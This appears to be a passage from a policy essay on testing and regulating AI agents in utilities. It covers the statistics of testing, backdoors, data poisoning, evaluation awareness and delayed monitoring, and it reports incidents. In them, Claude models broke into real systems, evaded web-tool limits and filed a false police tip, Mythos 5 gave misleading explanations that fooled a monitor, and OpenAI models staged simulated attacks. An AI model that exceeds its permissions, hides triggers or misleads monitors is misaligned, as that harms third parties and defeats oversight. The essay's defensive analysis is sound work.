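Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

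*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes all 3,000 tests, what statisticians call the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at one in 1,000. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is high for a busy system. If a utility's agent handles 200 work orders a day and fails at that upper bound, it will fail about 73 times a year. To support a rate of one in a million, testers would need three million tests without a failure.

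By this rule, Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs support an upper bound of 1 percent. But those runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times, and repeats of one scenario probably tend to end the same way. If they always did, AISI would have only 100 independent tests, and the bound would be 3 percent. GPT-5.5's 500 runs support a bound of 0.6 percent, or 3 percent if all repeats of a scenario count as one test.

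GPT-5.5's results also show that such a bound can mean little in another setting. The replays of the July incident started with the attack already under way, and the model frequently continued it. The two measures differ, because the replays also counted preparations for an attack. Still, the model had mostly held back in the 100 scenarios because of practical obstacles, and many of these were already out of the way in the replays.

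The same thing can happen at a waterworks. Suppose the vendor's 3,000 clean tests all used routine work orders, but 2 percent of real orders arrive in an emergency, when the agent fails 30 percent of the time. If *s* is the share of unfamiliar cases and *u* the failure rate in them, the overall rate is

(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *u*

With *p* at its bound of 0.1 percent, the overall rate is about 0.7 percent, seven times the maximum the tests seemed to show. An attacker would send the agent only the kind of order it handles badly, so *s* would be 1 for the attacker's orders. Passing additional routine tests lowers the bound on *p* but gives no information about *u*.

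A hidden trigger is harder to detect. If a poisoned dosing model misbehaves only during a flow pattern that occurs in one hour out of 10,000, a test on 3,000 randomly chosen hours has a 74 percent chance of missing it. A tester who suspects rare flows can add them to the test deliberately. But if the trigger is an arbitrary phrase known only to the attacker, the tester will almost certainly never type it, however many tests they run.

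Evaluation awareness reduces the effective sample size. If a model recognises 90 percent of the 3,000 tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no bound. The tester can't calculate the correction, because the best evidence of how often a model recognises tests is its own reasoning and answers.

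### Backdoors and poisoned data

Experiments support the worry about hidden triggers. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write unsafe code in a later year, and its backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time. When the researchers trained such models against examples of the models' bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Those models are long out of date, but the reasoning about untested triggers applies to any model.

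In that experiment, the developer planted the backdoor, but an outsider can try to plant one by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Many people had assumed that the attacker would need to supply a certain share of the data, which would have made large models hard to poison.

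The backdoor mostly made a model produce gibberish, so the study does not show that 250 documents would plant a subtle flaw in generated code, or work on today's much larger models. It does undermine rules that cap the percentage of unverified training documents. In a collection of a billion documents, a limit of 0.1 percent would let in a million, far more than 250.

Backdoor detection has made some progress. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that looks for traces a backdoor leaves inside a model, without needing to know the trigger. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made models give a fixed response, and recovered working triggers for five of six backdoors that made models write vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

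Those are good results, but the rule of three applies here too. With so few models, the exact calculation allows a true false-alarm rate as high as about 21 percent. The scanner missed about one in eight of the simpler backdoors, and an attacker who has read the paper can try to design one that it misses. The scanner also needs the model's files, which a utility renting a model over the internet doesn't have. A regulator could reasonably make developers run such scans, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act already calls for protection against poisoned data, but a clean scan would not prove that a model has no backdoor.

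### How late monitoring can be

If tests before release can't settle the question, regulators could rely more on monitoring models in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but its most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff used it under monitoring. The institute wants release in stages, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

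Monitoring finds actions that tests miss, but often too late to stop them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude using a basic flaw to run commands on somebody's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

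In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened seven months earlier, in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out, and the company found no further case of similar severity.

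That is a serious effort, and it makes it less likely that many break-ins went undiscovered. But the reviewer was also a model, and it was reading records in which an agent may have described an attack as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of these incidents, because Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning made its actions seem justified.

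AISI was much quicker, but even its three days would be far too long if the agent were changing the chlorine dose in a town's water.

### What a regulator could require instead

AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". The same principle applies to a waterworks. If an agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and a separate barrier stops 99 of every 100 attempts, harm gets through once in 100,000 tasks. Supporting that figure by testing the model alone would take 300,000 tests without a harmful attempt. Multiplying the two rates is optimistic, because an agent that meets a barrier may keep looking for a way around it, as Mythos 5 did. But engineers can inspect and repair a barrier much more easily than they can a model.

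The maintenance agent could have limited permissions, with an account that can read work orders and draft replies but cannot open valves. An inspector can check this by logging in as the agent and trying to open one. AISI now requires its staff to justify giving agents internet access. Limiting permissions does not remove all the risk, because the useful permissions are often the dangerous ones. An agent whose job is to adjust pressure settings can adjust them badly without exceeding its permissions.

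**Isolation.** A utility can run the agent on a network with no route to the internet or to the pump controllers, but a network meant to be isolated may not be. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner had built the test, and Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to be closed. A regulator should therefore ask for a connection test from inside the system, repeated after every change to the network, rather than accept a diagram. For the most dangerous equipment, leaving out the cable is better than relying on a firewall, although staff will still carry files in and out.

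A separate machine should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. The log should include the agent's commands and network connections, not only its explanations, since Mythos 5's explanations were misleading. Logs prevent nothing by themselves, and a small utility has nobody to read them. A regulator could test whether anyone is reading them by staging a harmless forbidden action and timing how long the alarm takes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute added live monitoring of its tests before resuming most of them this autumn.

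**Reversible actions.** An agent that edits configuration files can save every old version, and the system can hold each change for an hour before applying it, so an operator can easily cancel or undo a mistake. These safeguards work badly for physical processes, because nobody can recall underdosed water once it has left the plant. Actions that can't be undone need a person's approval in advance. But an operator who sees 200 requests a day from an agent that is nearly always right is likely to approve them without checking, so a rule should require approval only for a short list of actions.

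**Formal proof.** Nobody can prove that a large language model will always behave well, but engineers can prove how a small program placed between the model and the equipment will behave. For example, a short program could multiply disinfectant concentration by contact time and reject any dose below California's minimum. Unlike tests, a proof that the program always does this would cover every possible command from the model, including ones no tester thought of.

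The proof's conclusion holds only if its assumptions are true. The program calculates contact time from the flow of water. If a flow meter reads too low, the program overestimates how long the disinfectant has to work and accepts too small a dose, even though the proof is still valid. An attacker who controls the meter can therefore cause this failure in a proven program. A second meter of a different type would help, as would an inspector who asks what the proof assumes. Proof also suits limits that can be written as a formula, and no one has written one for "do not deceive the maintainer".

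Tests need to be repeated because behaviour changes between versions, sometimes for the worse. In AISI's simulations, the attack rate rose with each successive OpenAI model, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested Astra before its public release and published the warning in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). If a utility's agent had moved automatically from one of these models to the next, it could have behaved differently while keeping the same name.

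However, such tests are voluntary. In September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI's later results for the model were good, but customers could not have known that on the day of release.

A short test can detect a large change in behaviour. If a new version fails 7 percent of the time, 50 independent runs have a 97 percent chance of showing at least one failure. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000, as detecting a small change requires, takes 3,000 runs without a failure after every update. Newer models may also be able to distinguish a test from real use. A regulator could accept the 50-run test for an update that leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, and require the 3,000-run test, with scenarios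 the vendor has never seen, before the agent gets control of anything new.
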